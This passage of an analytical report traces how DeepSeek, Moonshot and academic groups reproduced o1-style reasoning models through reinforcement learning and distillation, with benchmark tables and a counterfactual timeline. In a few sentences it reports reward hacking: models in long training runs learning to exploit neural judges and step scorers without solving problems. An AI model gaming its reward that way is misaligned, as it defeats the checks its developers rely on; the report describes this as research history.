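Rush's lecture prompted Lambert to reconsider. In early December, nearly three months after the launch, he argued in Interconnects that o1 could be a single model that writes one long chain of thought, and that OpenAI could have trained it mainly by rewarding correct final answers. He also explained how OpenAI could have produced the thinking-time curve without any search. It could have sampled the model many times on each question, grouped the answers by the number of tokens used, and plotted the accuracy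 of each group. He still expected OpenAI to use other language models to find errors in failed chains and suggest how to continue.

A reader who commented on that article had reached the simpler view in September, because OpenAI had said o1 was a model rather than a system and each printed chain was one continuous text. Lambert's early posts then convinced the reader that o1 might be using search after all. The launch material therefore supported the right answer without ruling out a plausible wrong one.

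The search hypothesis survived in published research for longer. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, offered a roadmap for reproducing o1 that December. The researchers, from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, divided the task into four parts:

- **Policy initialisation:** prepare a base model and give it human-like habits of reasoning, through prompts or worked examples.
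- **Reward design:** turn rare rewards for final answers into frequent rewards for steps.
- **Search:** look for better solutions both during training and while answering.
- **Learning:** train the model on what the search finds.

Zeng and colleagues identified six habits in the samples OpenAI published: analysing the problem, dividing it up, working through the parts, proposing alternatives, checking, and correcting. They were right to make reinforcement learning central and to start from a capable base model. But a lab that followed their whole plan would have built search and step-by-step rewards that it probably didn't need, and might have taught the model habits that Brown says appeared without anyone designing them.

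OpenAI did not publish its recipe, so the guesses can only be checked against its researchers' remarks and against rival models that worked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the o-series, after the company announced o3 in December, as "just" language models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with well-defined goals. The next month, DeepSeek's R1 showed that rewards for final answers could be enough, and DeepSeek reported that its own trials of step rewards and tree search had failed. R1 does not prove that OpenAI used the same recipe. But in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face calls the evidence "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance.

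The simplest hypothesis, guess and check, therefore came closest. It needed one change, because a model trained with GRPO also learns from its wrong attempts. The main objection, that guess and check might not teach a model to correct itself, was wrong.

A week after the launch, Friedland (2024) reported in CSET's newsletter the belief that o1 had learned from human-written reasoning. This conflicted with OpenAI's account. Rush and Ritter quote a video in which an OpenAI researcher says that a model could do better by using reinforcement learning to improve its own chains of thought than by learning from chains that people had written. Lambert believed for nearly three months that o1 used search and step rewards, and this belief remained common until DeepSeek published its report in January 2025.

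These errors probably make the problem look harder than it was for a rival lab. Most outside commentators could only compare explanations, while a lab with enough chips could test them, starting with the one that took the least compute to test. Lambert's September account was still his published view when DeepSeek previewed R1.

### Which kinds of help rivals received

OpenAI gave rivals strong proof of feasibility. They could confirm o1-preview's ability themselves, and the curves and the unreleased o1's scores suggested that further investment would bring further gains. But OpenAI gave them only a broad direction and left them to work out the reward and whether to use search.

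Rivals could also study the model's behaviour, although this was harder than it sounds. Jason Wei, who had by then joined OpenAI and helped build o1, wrote in a post quoted by Willison that it was not easy to find questions that GPT-4o failed, o1 answered well and he could grade. The launch put some commercial pressure on rivals, but o1-preview was slow and expensive, and at first developers could use it only if they had spent at least $1,000 with OpenAI. Interconnects reported that Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, compared the launch to that of GPT-3, an early model for developers, rather than that of ChatGPT.

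OpenAI withheld the method itself and most of the text that would have been useful for training.

Much of the technical help to rivals came from the blog post rather than the product. A customer who hadn't read the post would have noticed slower and better answers, a summary of the reasoning and a charge for hidden tokens. OpenAI could have sold the same model without publishing the post's two curves, its statement about reinforcement learning or its raw chains of thought.

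## September 2024 to January 2025: how the first o1-level models were made

Four developers outside OpenAI showed reasoning models within 130 days of o1-preview.

| Date | Days after o1-preview | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | 65 | k0-math | Moonshot |
| 20 November 2024 | 69 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek |
| 28 November 2024 | 77 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba |
| 19 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google |
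| 20 January 2025 | 130 | R1 | DeepSeek |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot |

The November models were previews or specialized models. Moonshot's k0-math reached 83% of the score of o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on AIME, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*. It also sometimes failed simple problems or took unnecessarily complicated steps. DeepSeek advertised R1-Lite-Preview as matching o1-preview on AIME and MATH. The two models released on 20 January came close to the full o1, according to the scores their developers reported. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH.

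| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% | 96.2% | – |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| o1, version of 17 December | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it found o1 hard to access from mainland China. R1 came out 34 days after the version of o1 that it matched. But in September OpenAI already had a model that scored 74.4% on AIME, so it probably led DeepSeek by at least four months at roughly that level.

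### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first built an experimental model called R1-Zero. Developers usually train a base model on many worked examples before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers skipped this stage because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

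At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. It earned one reward when a program confirmed the answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning, and it avoided using a second neural network as the judge because in long training runs a model tends to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

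Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

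The model also began to check its own work. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" in the model's reasoning and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Hunter Lightman had seen the same behavior in OpenAI's early model.

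DeepSeek used GRPO with much looser limits than in *DeepSeekMath*. It cut the penalty for drifting from the reference copy from 0.04 to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it started. In the next round of training, for R1 itself, DeepSeek set the clipping limit *ε* to 10, compared with a common value of 0.2. A token in a right answer could then become 11 times as likely in one update before the limit took effect. DeepSeek found that a lower limit discarded the training signal from many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

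### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well but was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek made R1 in four further stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on these examples. The resulting model followed instructions much better, but its AIME score was only 59.0%.
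2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. AIME recovered to 74.0%.
3. It had this model answer many more questions and kept about 600,000 correct reasoning samples. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual answers and other work, and trained V3-Base on the combined set. AIME rose to 78.1%, and the score on one test of practical code editing went from 25.6% to 44.8%.
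4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Neural judges of helpfulness and safety took part only in the last 400, because longer use taught the model to exploit them. AIME reached 79.8%, and scores on tests of what users prefer rose sharply.

These four stages raised R1-Zero's AIME score by about two points and lowered its GPQA Diamond score by about four. They mostly turned a model that already reasoned well into a product. A lab that wanted a model only for its own researchers could have stopped much earlier, which is one reason release dates are a poor guide to when a lab first has a capability.

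The final training runs were short. On 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80. DeepSeek estimates that both runs and the data for R1 cost $294,000 in rented computing time. That figure excludes V3-Base, which cost about $6 million, and all the earlier experiments.

### What DeepSeek tried and abandoned

DeepSeek had tried the two methods that most outside readers expected to find in o1. One was to build process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. This raised three problems, the first being that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step was right was also hard, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. Finally, the model learned to exploit the scorer, so DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the scorer. Step scores helped choose among finished answers,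 but in large training runs the benefit did not justify the computing power.

DeepSeek also tried tree search, which DeepMind had used for Go. The model split its answer into parts, and a second network guided the search through possible continuations. The number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in Go, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The guiding network was also hard to train well enough for the model to keep improving from its own searches.

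DeepSeek's early attempts with small models also failed. It first ran reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

These failures count against the idea that DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's recipe. A team with the recipe would probably have gone straight to training a large model with rewards for final answers.

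DeepSeek credits Daya Guo and *Math-Shepherd*'s lead author, Peiyi Wang, with showing that rewards for final answers were enough to produce long chains of thought. R1's core contributors also included Zhihong Shao, *DeepSeekMath*'s lead author, and Junxiao Song, who had proposed GRPO. So some of R1's researchers had to give up their own earlier methods, such as automated step scoring, to succeed.

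### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot reached a similar design. Its technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), describes a simple form of reinforcement learning without tree search, step scoring or a second network to predict how well an attempt will go. The Kimi team let the model write up to 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy kept rising with length. To make such long attempts practical, they reused large parts of earlier ones.

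Moonshot first trained its model on examples of long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek started R1-Zero's reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Moonshot's model then developed its own strategies during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a comparison of Kimi k1.5 and R1 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the long answers were accurate but expensive. Moonshot therefore ran a second round that rewarded shorter answers, which shortened the average answer by about 20% on AIME and 10% on MATH-500. Kimi k1.5 could also reason about images, which R1 could not.

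OpenAI had not told anyone to leave out search and step scores. Two Chinese companies left out both and published on the same day. Each had probably found by experiment that this worked, though staff and rumours move between Chinese labs, and neither company published a running record of its work.

### Proof and direction

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had long argued for making models bigger. According to KrASIA, by the launch of k0-math he was telling reporters that the emphasis had moved to reinforcement learning. In its technical report, Moonshot's Kimi team cited OpenAI's o1 post for the idea of training a chain of thought with reinforcement learning, and said earlier published work had not produced competitive results. DeepSeek, in the first version of its report, credited the o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. Both companies therefore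 treated o1 as an important advance, but neither said when its project began or what it would have done without o1.

Six days after R1 came out, the investment firm Shixiang gathered dozens of Chinese researchers and investors to discuss it. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated summary in *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One participant said that getting from o1 to R1 was not easy, but that followers "can see what the finish line looks like" and can check their progress against it. Another estimated that followers need about a tenth of the computing power because they do not repeat the explorer's failed attempts. A third view was that R1 had caught up quickly because the task was not especially difficult, since a reasoning model's architecture is much like an ordinary model's and reinforcement learning had only made its choices more accurate. These were outsiders'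 opinions about DeepSeek, and they support both the explanation that seeing o1 helped followers and the explanation that the task was not especially difficult.

DeepSeek's report suggests that the company committed to training its largest model after o1 was public. DeepSeek says that promising results on a model of about 32 billion parameters gave it the confidence to do so. The 32-billion-parameter model in its experiments came from Alibaba's Qwen family and was apparently Qwen2.5-32B, which Guo and colleagues use elsewhere in the report. Alibaba released that model on 19 September 2024, a week after o1-preview. The failed runs on smaller models may have come before o1, but the report doesn't date them.

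DeepSeek could have done this work in the 69 days before its preview. A run of R1-Zero's length takes just over a week, so there was time for several attempts, because the company already had the training software, maths problems and staff from its earlier work on maths. A lab starting from nothing on 12 September would have found it much harder.

There is also reason to think DeepSeek needed a push. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues had doubted that reinforcement learning added to a model's ability, and a team with that doubt had little reason to run it for 10,400 steps on its largest model. OpenAI's rising training curve was evidence against the doubt. The most likely cause of DeepSeek's change of mind is o1, though a stronger base model might also have caused it.

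While o1 was still new, Moonshot updated its Kimi chatbot, expanding its web search and presenting it as able to "think and reflect". Jiang likened the improvement to o1 in a South China Morning Post report, *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*. The update shows that a competitor wanted an answer to o1 on the market early, but it is weak evidence of how far Moonshot's training had progressed.

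### Copying o1's outputs

OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought partly to stop others from training on it. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, showed on 25 November that this protection was incomplete. The group, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had spent the weeks after o1's launch developing its own method, which searched a tree of possible solutions, picked out paths that included wrong turns, and used a language model to add reflection and correction. For the second part of the project, the group took a simpler approach and trained another model on long solutions it had asked o1 to write.

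The researchers collected competition problems with numerical answers and removed those that needed a proof or a picture. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite existing solutions in more detail, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight maths model, on the rewritten solutions to get it used to long answers. They then trained it on tens of thousands of samples obtained from o1 models. They used no reinforcement learning.

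| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

The copy solved only one more problem out of 30 than o1-preview, so the two seem about equal in competition maths. The copy was also narrow. When Huang and colleagues trained a general-purpose Qwen model on about 10,000 similar samples, it became less likely to go along with users' false claims, but its accuracy on a Chinese test of factual knowledge fell from 69% to 63%.

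The university group acknowledged that getting long reasoning out of o1 took careful prompting, but withheld the details because of OpenAI's terms of use, so it is unclear how closely its samples resembled o1's hidden text. Still, the group obtained them within 11 weeks of the launch, so a company could have done the same. The group said that such copying was already widespread among projects claiming to have reproduced o1 and that few admitted it, but it didn't name any of them. It also warned that a model trained this way will struggle to surpass the model it copies, and that a lab that relies on copying doesn't learn how to make the next advance.

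A rival might have worked out the method unaided, but it could collect these samples only because OpenAI had released o1.

### The distillation dispute over R1

In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. It did not publish the evidence at the time. The accusation was plausible because distillation works well. After DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, the model scored 47.0% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning, it scored 72.6%. A lab with o1's full reasoning could have saved itself a lot of work.

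According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that its base model had learned from the open web, which contains plenty of text written by AI. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not copied, but that other labs' success with the recipe suggested it had not needed to.

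In the technical report, Guo and colleagues write that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers from OpenAI models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. They say they added none on purpose. The data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so these pages could have contained answers from GPT-4 but not o1's reasoning. GPT-4's answers may have given V3-Base a better start in maths, but they could not have shown it how to reason for thousands of tokens and recover from mistakes, because GPT-4 rarely did so.

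DeepSeek also ran a control experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before anyone could use o1, so it could not have learned from o1's outputs. DeepSeek gave the model about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning and compared the result with Alibaba's finished version, which had been through ordinary further training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
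|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | – |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct (Alibaba's version) | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero (DeepSeek's version) | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The score nearly tripled on the 2024 exam and nearly quadrupled on the 2025 exam, whose questions did not exist when Alibaba released the model. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve the reasoning of a model that has never seen a reasoning model's output. DeepSeek had reported early failures with small models, but this small model improved, presumably because Alibaba had already trained it heavily on maths.

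The control experiment cannot show that R1 did not benefit from OpenAI's outputs, because its score of 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%. It also tests only the method behind R1-Zero, not R1's later training stages, in which DeepSeek used written examples of reasoning. Readers have to rely on DeepSeek's statement that those examples came from R1-Zero.

The researchers had seen o1 even though the base model had not, and this matters more for the question of release. By the time they reported the experiment, they knew that long chains of thought worked, that accuracy kept rising with more training, and what the model's self-correction should look like. Knowing any of this could have led them to persist for 10,000 updates instead of stopping at 1,000. Testing whether they needed o1 would require a dated training run from before September 2024, and DeepSeek has published none.

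### Parallel invention

Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, publicly congratulated DeepSeek in the same week that the company accused it of distillation. He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed that the lab had "independently found" some of the core ideas behind o1. Both claims can be true, because a lab can work out the ideas behind a method itself and also train on a competitor's answers.

Chen's remark carries some weight because it didn't help his employer and he could compare DeepSeek's method with how OpenAI had trained o1. It confirms that the two methods overlapped. But "independently" could mean two things. It could mean that DeepSeek worked out its method without seeing OpenAI's, which its failed experiments and published details make very likely. It could also mean that DeepSeek was on course to build a model like R1 even if o1 had never appeared. Chen could judge the first claim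 from the paper, but he had no special knowledge of the second.

DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI that the result was possible, so R1 was closer to independent rediscovery of a method than to true parallel invention.

### Why richer labs were not first

Google and Anthropic were both richer than DeepSeek, yet both released their first reasoning models later. Google's came out 29 days after DeepSeek's preview, and Anthropic's came out on 24 February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview. A shortage of computing power cannot explain why they were later, because DeepSeek's final runs used 512 chips for less than 12 days, which either company could have spared.

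The labs' different priorities are a better explanation. Participants at the Shixiang meeting thought the big American labs had put their computing power into work they considered more valuable, while DeepSeek had given up images and other projects to concentrate on language. If so, every lab learned the same thing from o1's release, and the smaller company acted on it sooner. Noam Brown's account of a lab that redirected its research only after seeing o1 also fits this explanation.

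Google and Anthropic may instead have had reasoning models that they did not release. When DeepSeek's preview appeared in November 2024, outside commentators were suggesting that Anthropic had one in-house and was using its reasoning to improve its ordinary Claude models, or that both companies were still testing theirs for safety. The meeting's summary also mentions that leading companies may have been hiding their best models, and predicts that R1 would make this harder. These were guesses by people with no access to the labs. If they were right, the richer labs were faster than their release dates suggest, which strengthens the case that rivals were already close. It would also mean that more than one company had a capability as important as o1's without the others being sure of it.

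Testing and approval could explain Google's month. Anthropic's five months are harder to explain that way, but it chose to build one model that could answer either quickly or at length, which may have taken longer than building a separate reasoning model.

### The wait for a base model

DeepSeek could not have made R1 much sooner, whatever OpenAI had told it. R1 depends on the V3 model family, which DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024, 25 days before R1. V3-Base must have been finished somewhat before its release, but its training data ran to July 2024, so it did not exist when the first rumours about Q* appeared.

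The results of these experiments depended heavily on the base model. With similar reinforcement learning and no examples from a stronger model, Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME, Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% and V3-Base reached 77.9%. The models also differed in their training data, so size explains only part of the gap. If DeepSeek had known the whole recipe in September but had only Qwen2.5-32B to use it on, it would have matched o1-preview and fallen well short of o1.

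DeepSeek therefore spent only some of the 130 days finding the method, the part that OpenAI's secrecy could lengthen. It also had to finish V3-Base, which it was building anyway to compete with ordinary chat models. While the two kinds of work overlapped, hiding the method didn't delay DeepSeek, because DeepSeek would have had to wait for the base model regardless. For a rival that already has a strong base model, the whole delay is the time needed to find the method.

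## 2025: copying after DeepSeek published R1, and how long it might have taken without o1

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a technical report, which was far more than OpenAI had released for o1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce R1 without the training data and settings that DeepSeek withheld.

Some researchers repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a different base model, which tests whether the published method works. Others distilled R1 or another reasoning model, which is quicker but requires a released model whose reasoning people can see.

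### Rerunning the reinforcement learning

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, had a small version running by 24 January, four days after R1 came out. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. One of the models had 3 billion parameters, and their example for training it needs only two graphics chips. Jiayi Pan, who led the work, claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game", though The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's "viral AI chatbot". TinyZero was a quick, cheap check that the training loop worked, and does not show how long a lab would need to build a model like R1.

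Two Chinese groups tried a harder test, matching DeepSeek's result with Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had reported that its own reinforcement learning brought that model to 47% on AIME 2024. Anyone could download the base model, so other teams could start from the same point.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 48.1% in March. The team, from the AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used 129,000 maths and reasoning problems and rewarded the model only for correct answers. After 1,100 training steps, they trained it for another 100 on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts. They say they needed a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. But their model generated 64 answers to each of 128 questions at each step, or 8,192 in all, whereas R1-Zero generated 512. If DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run also used 512 answers per step, it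 generated about 5 million answers in training, compared with about 9.8 million for Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the team's method probably wasn't ten times as efficient.

Hu and colleagues used PPO, GRPO's predecessor, in which a setting called *λ* controls how strongly the reward at the end of an answer counts for the tokens before it. With no other discounting, a token *k* places before the end receives the final reward with this weight:

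weight = *λ*ᵏ

The usual default for *λ* is 0.95, which gives a token 100 places from the end a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. In a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, the reward then has almost no direct effect on the early steps. With *λ* at 1, every token gets the full weight. Hu and colleagues found that training was unstable at 0.95 and steady at 1. A later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did much worse than GRPO on MATH at 0.95 and almost as well at 1. A team that tried PPO on long reasoning before o1 and kept the default could easily have concluded that the idea did not work.

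### What DeepSeek's recipe left out

On 17 March, 56 days after R1, a group from the TikTok owner ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO* (2025). It reports scoring 50% with the same Qwen2.5-32B base model, using 17,000 maths problems and half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. The group's first attempt, with ordinary GRPO, had scored only 30%. Other teams were having similar trouble, and the group suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its report. The group then added five changes, one at a time.

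| Training setup | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Also ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Also raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Also penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Also give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Also replace questions the model always or never solves | 50% |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47% |

Two of the changes concern answer length. A program that marks every cut-off answer as wrong also penalizes good reasoning that hit the length limit. The group first left such answers out of the training, then added a penalty that began at 16,384 tokens and grew until the limit of 20,480.

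The clipping limit holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With *ε* at 0.2, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before the limit takes effect, while a token at 90% can rise almost to certainty. The model therefore puts more and more probability on tokens that were already likely, and after a while its answers to a question are nearly identical. The group raised the upper limit to 0.28, still far tighter than DeepSeek's limit of 10 for R1, and left the lower one at 0.2.

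Ordinary GRPO also averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learns little from long chains of good reasoning and is hardly discouraged from writing long stretches of gibberish. Counting all tokens equally added just one point but made training more stable.

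The final change added the most. The team kept sampling until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers. As the model improves, it answers a growing number of questions correctly on every attempt, and those questions give GRPO no training signal.

DeepSeek's published score was probably as useful to this group as its method. When its own model scored 30%, the group knew something was wrong because DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model. Without that figure, the natural comparison would have been Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the version Alibaba had given ordinary further training. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 26.7% for that model. The test procedures differed slightly, but a gain of about three points would not have persuaded many research directors to pay for a bigger run. A lab working in 2024 without o1 or R1 could have tried the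 right approach, obtained this result and abandoned the approach.

### Training on another model's outputs

Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, looked for the simplest way to get o1-like reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate a chain of thought and an answer for each. They then chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them for 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 an hour, not counting the data or earlier experiments.

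The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers kept it from finishing early by replacing the marker that ended its reasoning with the word "Wait". Gemini itself scored 60.0% in their test. Only 54% of the 1,000 examples had a correct answer, so the model seems to have learned how to work through problems more than it learned specific solutions.

The s1 model was trained on Gemini's chain of thought, which Google let developers see. It did not use DeepSeek's weights or paper. OpenAI could hide o1's reasoning, but once a competitor showed its own model's reasoning, anyone could collect similar text from that model.

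Hugging Face set out to rebuild the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had not published. In its 10 February update, *Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face describes running R1 on 512 H100 chips to produce 800,000 solutions to 400,000 maths problems in a few days. At its reported rate of 15 to 25 solutions per chip-hour, this took 32,000 to 53,000 chip-hours, or roughly $64,000 to $107,000 at the same $2 an hour. About 220,000 problems had a solution that passed the checks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the higher-quality part of this data solved 36.7% of AIME. The model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solved 43.3%, or two more questions on the 30-question exam.

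Hugging Face did not convincingly match DeepSeek's small model until 26 May, 126 days after R1, when its own model scored 52.7% against DeepSeek's 51.3%. Hugging Face's *Open R1* lists this as the first of three steps. The second was to repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and the third was to repeat the whole sequence of training stages. The page does not report that either was completed.

| Project | Date in 2025 | Method | Starting model | Training data | Compute or cost | AIME 2024 |
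|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 24 January | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | Under $30 | – |
| s1 | January | Gemini's outputs | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples | 7 chip-hours of training | 56.7% |
| Open R1, first model | 10 February | R1's outputs | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94,000 problems | 32,000–53,000 chip-hours to generate the full data | 36.7% |
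| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems | – | 48.1% |
| DAPO | 17 March | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | – | 50% |
| Open R1, later model | 26 May | R1's outputs | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 examples | – | 52.7% |

None of these models is close to R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME. The nearest in Zhang and colleagues' survey is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from a project called AM, trained on 1.4 million examples that included many of R1's outputs. It scored 76.5% on AIME and 97.0% on MATH-500, where R1 scored 97.3%. The MATH-500 scores call for some caution because several of the public data sets contained questions from that test.

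No outside group in the survey came close to R1's performance by reinforcement learning alone. The survey lists 15 models that outside groups trained with reinforcement learning, and none has more than 32 billion parameters, while R1's base model has 671 billion. Few groups could afford a run of that size, and those that wanted a model as good as R1 could download it. These projects show how fast researchers reproduced the method, but not how fast a competitor could have built an equally good model from the paper.

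DeepSeek's R1 paper ended the argument over which method to use. Muennighoff and colleagues recall that people trying to copy o1 had tried tree search and having several models work together. All 15 models in the survey learned from a reward for correct answers, in some cases with a smaller adjustment for format or length.

### Three levels of disclosure

Rivals had different amounts of information at different times, and they moved faster when they had more.

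| What others could see | Starting date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours of Q* and related research papers | 22 November 2023 | No public match in 295 days |
| A product whose maker hid the method | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview after 69 days, R1 after 130 |
| A published method and weights | 20 January 2025 | A toy version after 4 days; DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result beaten within about two months |

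The pattern fits the view that release makes copying possible, but base models also improved over the same 18 months. Every project in the longer table above started from a Qwen2.5 model, which nobody outside Alibaba had when Q* was only a rumour. Hugging Face reported in February that people had not managed to get similar gains from Meta's Llama 3. It also mentioned work suggesting that some base models could already be prompted to check their own reasoning. Some of the speed of copying in 2025 probably came from Alibaba's training rather than DeepSeek's paper.

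More teams were also trying, which tends to bring the first success sooner even if no single team works faster. By May 2025, ByteDance, Tencent, Microsoft and Xiaomi had all contributed models or data sets to the work that Zhang and colleagues surveyed. These teams had also seen o1, so the R1 paper added to what they had already learned from OpenAI.

The targets also differed. DeepSeek needed 130 days to build a model that rivalled the full o1, while the teams that needed about two months were matching a much weaker model with a known score. The 295 days are only a minimum, because OpenAI ended the period by releasing o1-preview. Without that release, the period might have lasted another month or another two years. The comparison supports the claim that disclosure speeds up copying, but it doesn't show by how much.

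### If OpenAI had kept o1 internal

The missing quantity is *P*, the time from 12 September 2024 that the first rival would have needed if OpenAI had never released or announced o1. It has three parts:

*P* = *L* + *F* + *M*

Here *L* is the time until a rival learns that the idea works, or believes it firmly enough to commit a lot of computing power. *F* is the time it takes to find the approach, and *M* is the time it takes to make a full model with it. If the stages overlap, the sum is too high.

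The estimate starts from DeepSeek's actual record. OpenAI's release reduced *L* to zero. DeepSeek had a working approach by the time it released its own preview, so *F* was at most 69 days, and *M* was about 61 days. DeepSeek could not have gone much faster because it had to wait for V3's base model.

The three cases below are illustrations based on assumptions, and no source has measured their figures. All three assume that OpenAI uses o1 only for its own work, that no leak is more convincing than the stories about Q* and Strawberry, and that the rival is aiming for a model about as good as R1.

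| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*, learning that it works | 0 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| *F*, finding the approach | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| *M*, making the model | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| *P*, total | 5 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| First rival model | February 2025 | August 2025 | May 2026 |
| Delay beyond the actual 130 days | Under 1 month | About 7 months | About 16 months |

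The low case assumes that at least one rival was already running large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of thought by September 2024 and planned to continue. Without o1, that rival would have missed only the hints in OpenAI's blog post, and its search would have taken about three weeks longer. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate, given its earlier work on maths.

The middle case assumes rivals have the idea but test it only on a small scale. In the first months of 2025 one of them tries it on a newer base model, perhaps as a routine follow-up to *DeepSeekMath*, and the score keeps rising longer than anyone expected. The team then spends four months ruling out tree search and step-by-step scoring and fixing faults like the ones the DAPO group found. The team has no published score to aim for, so it takes longer than DeepSeek did.

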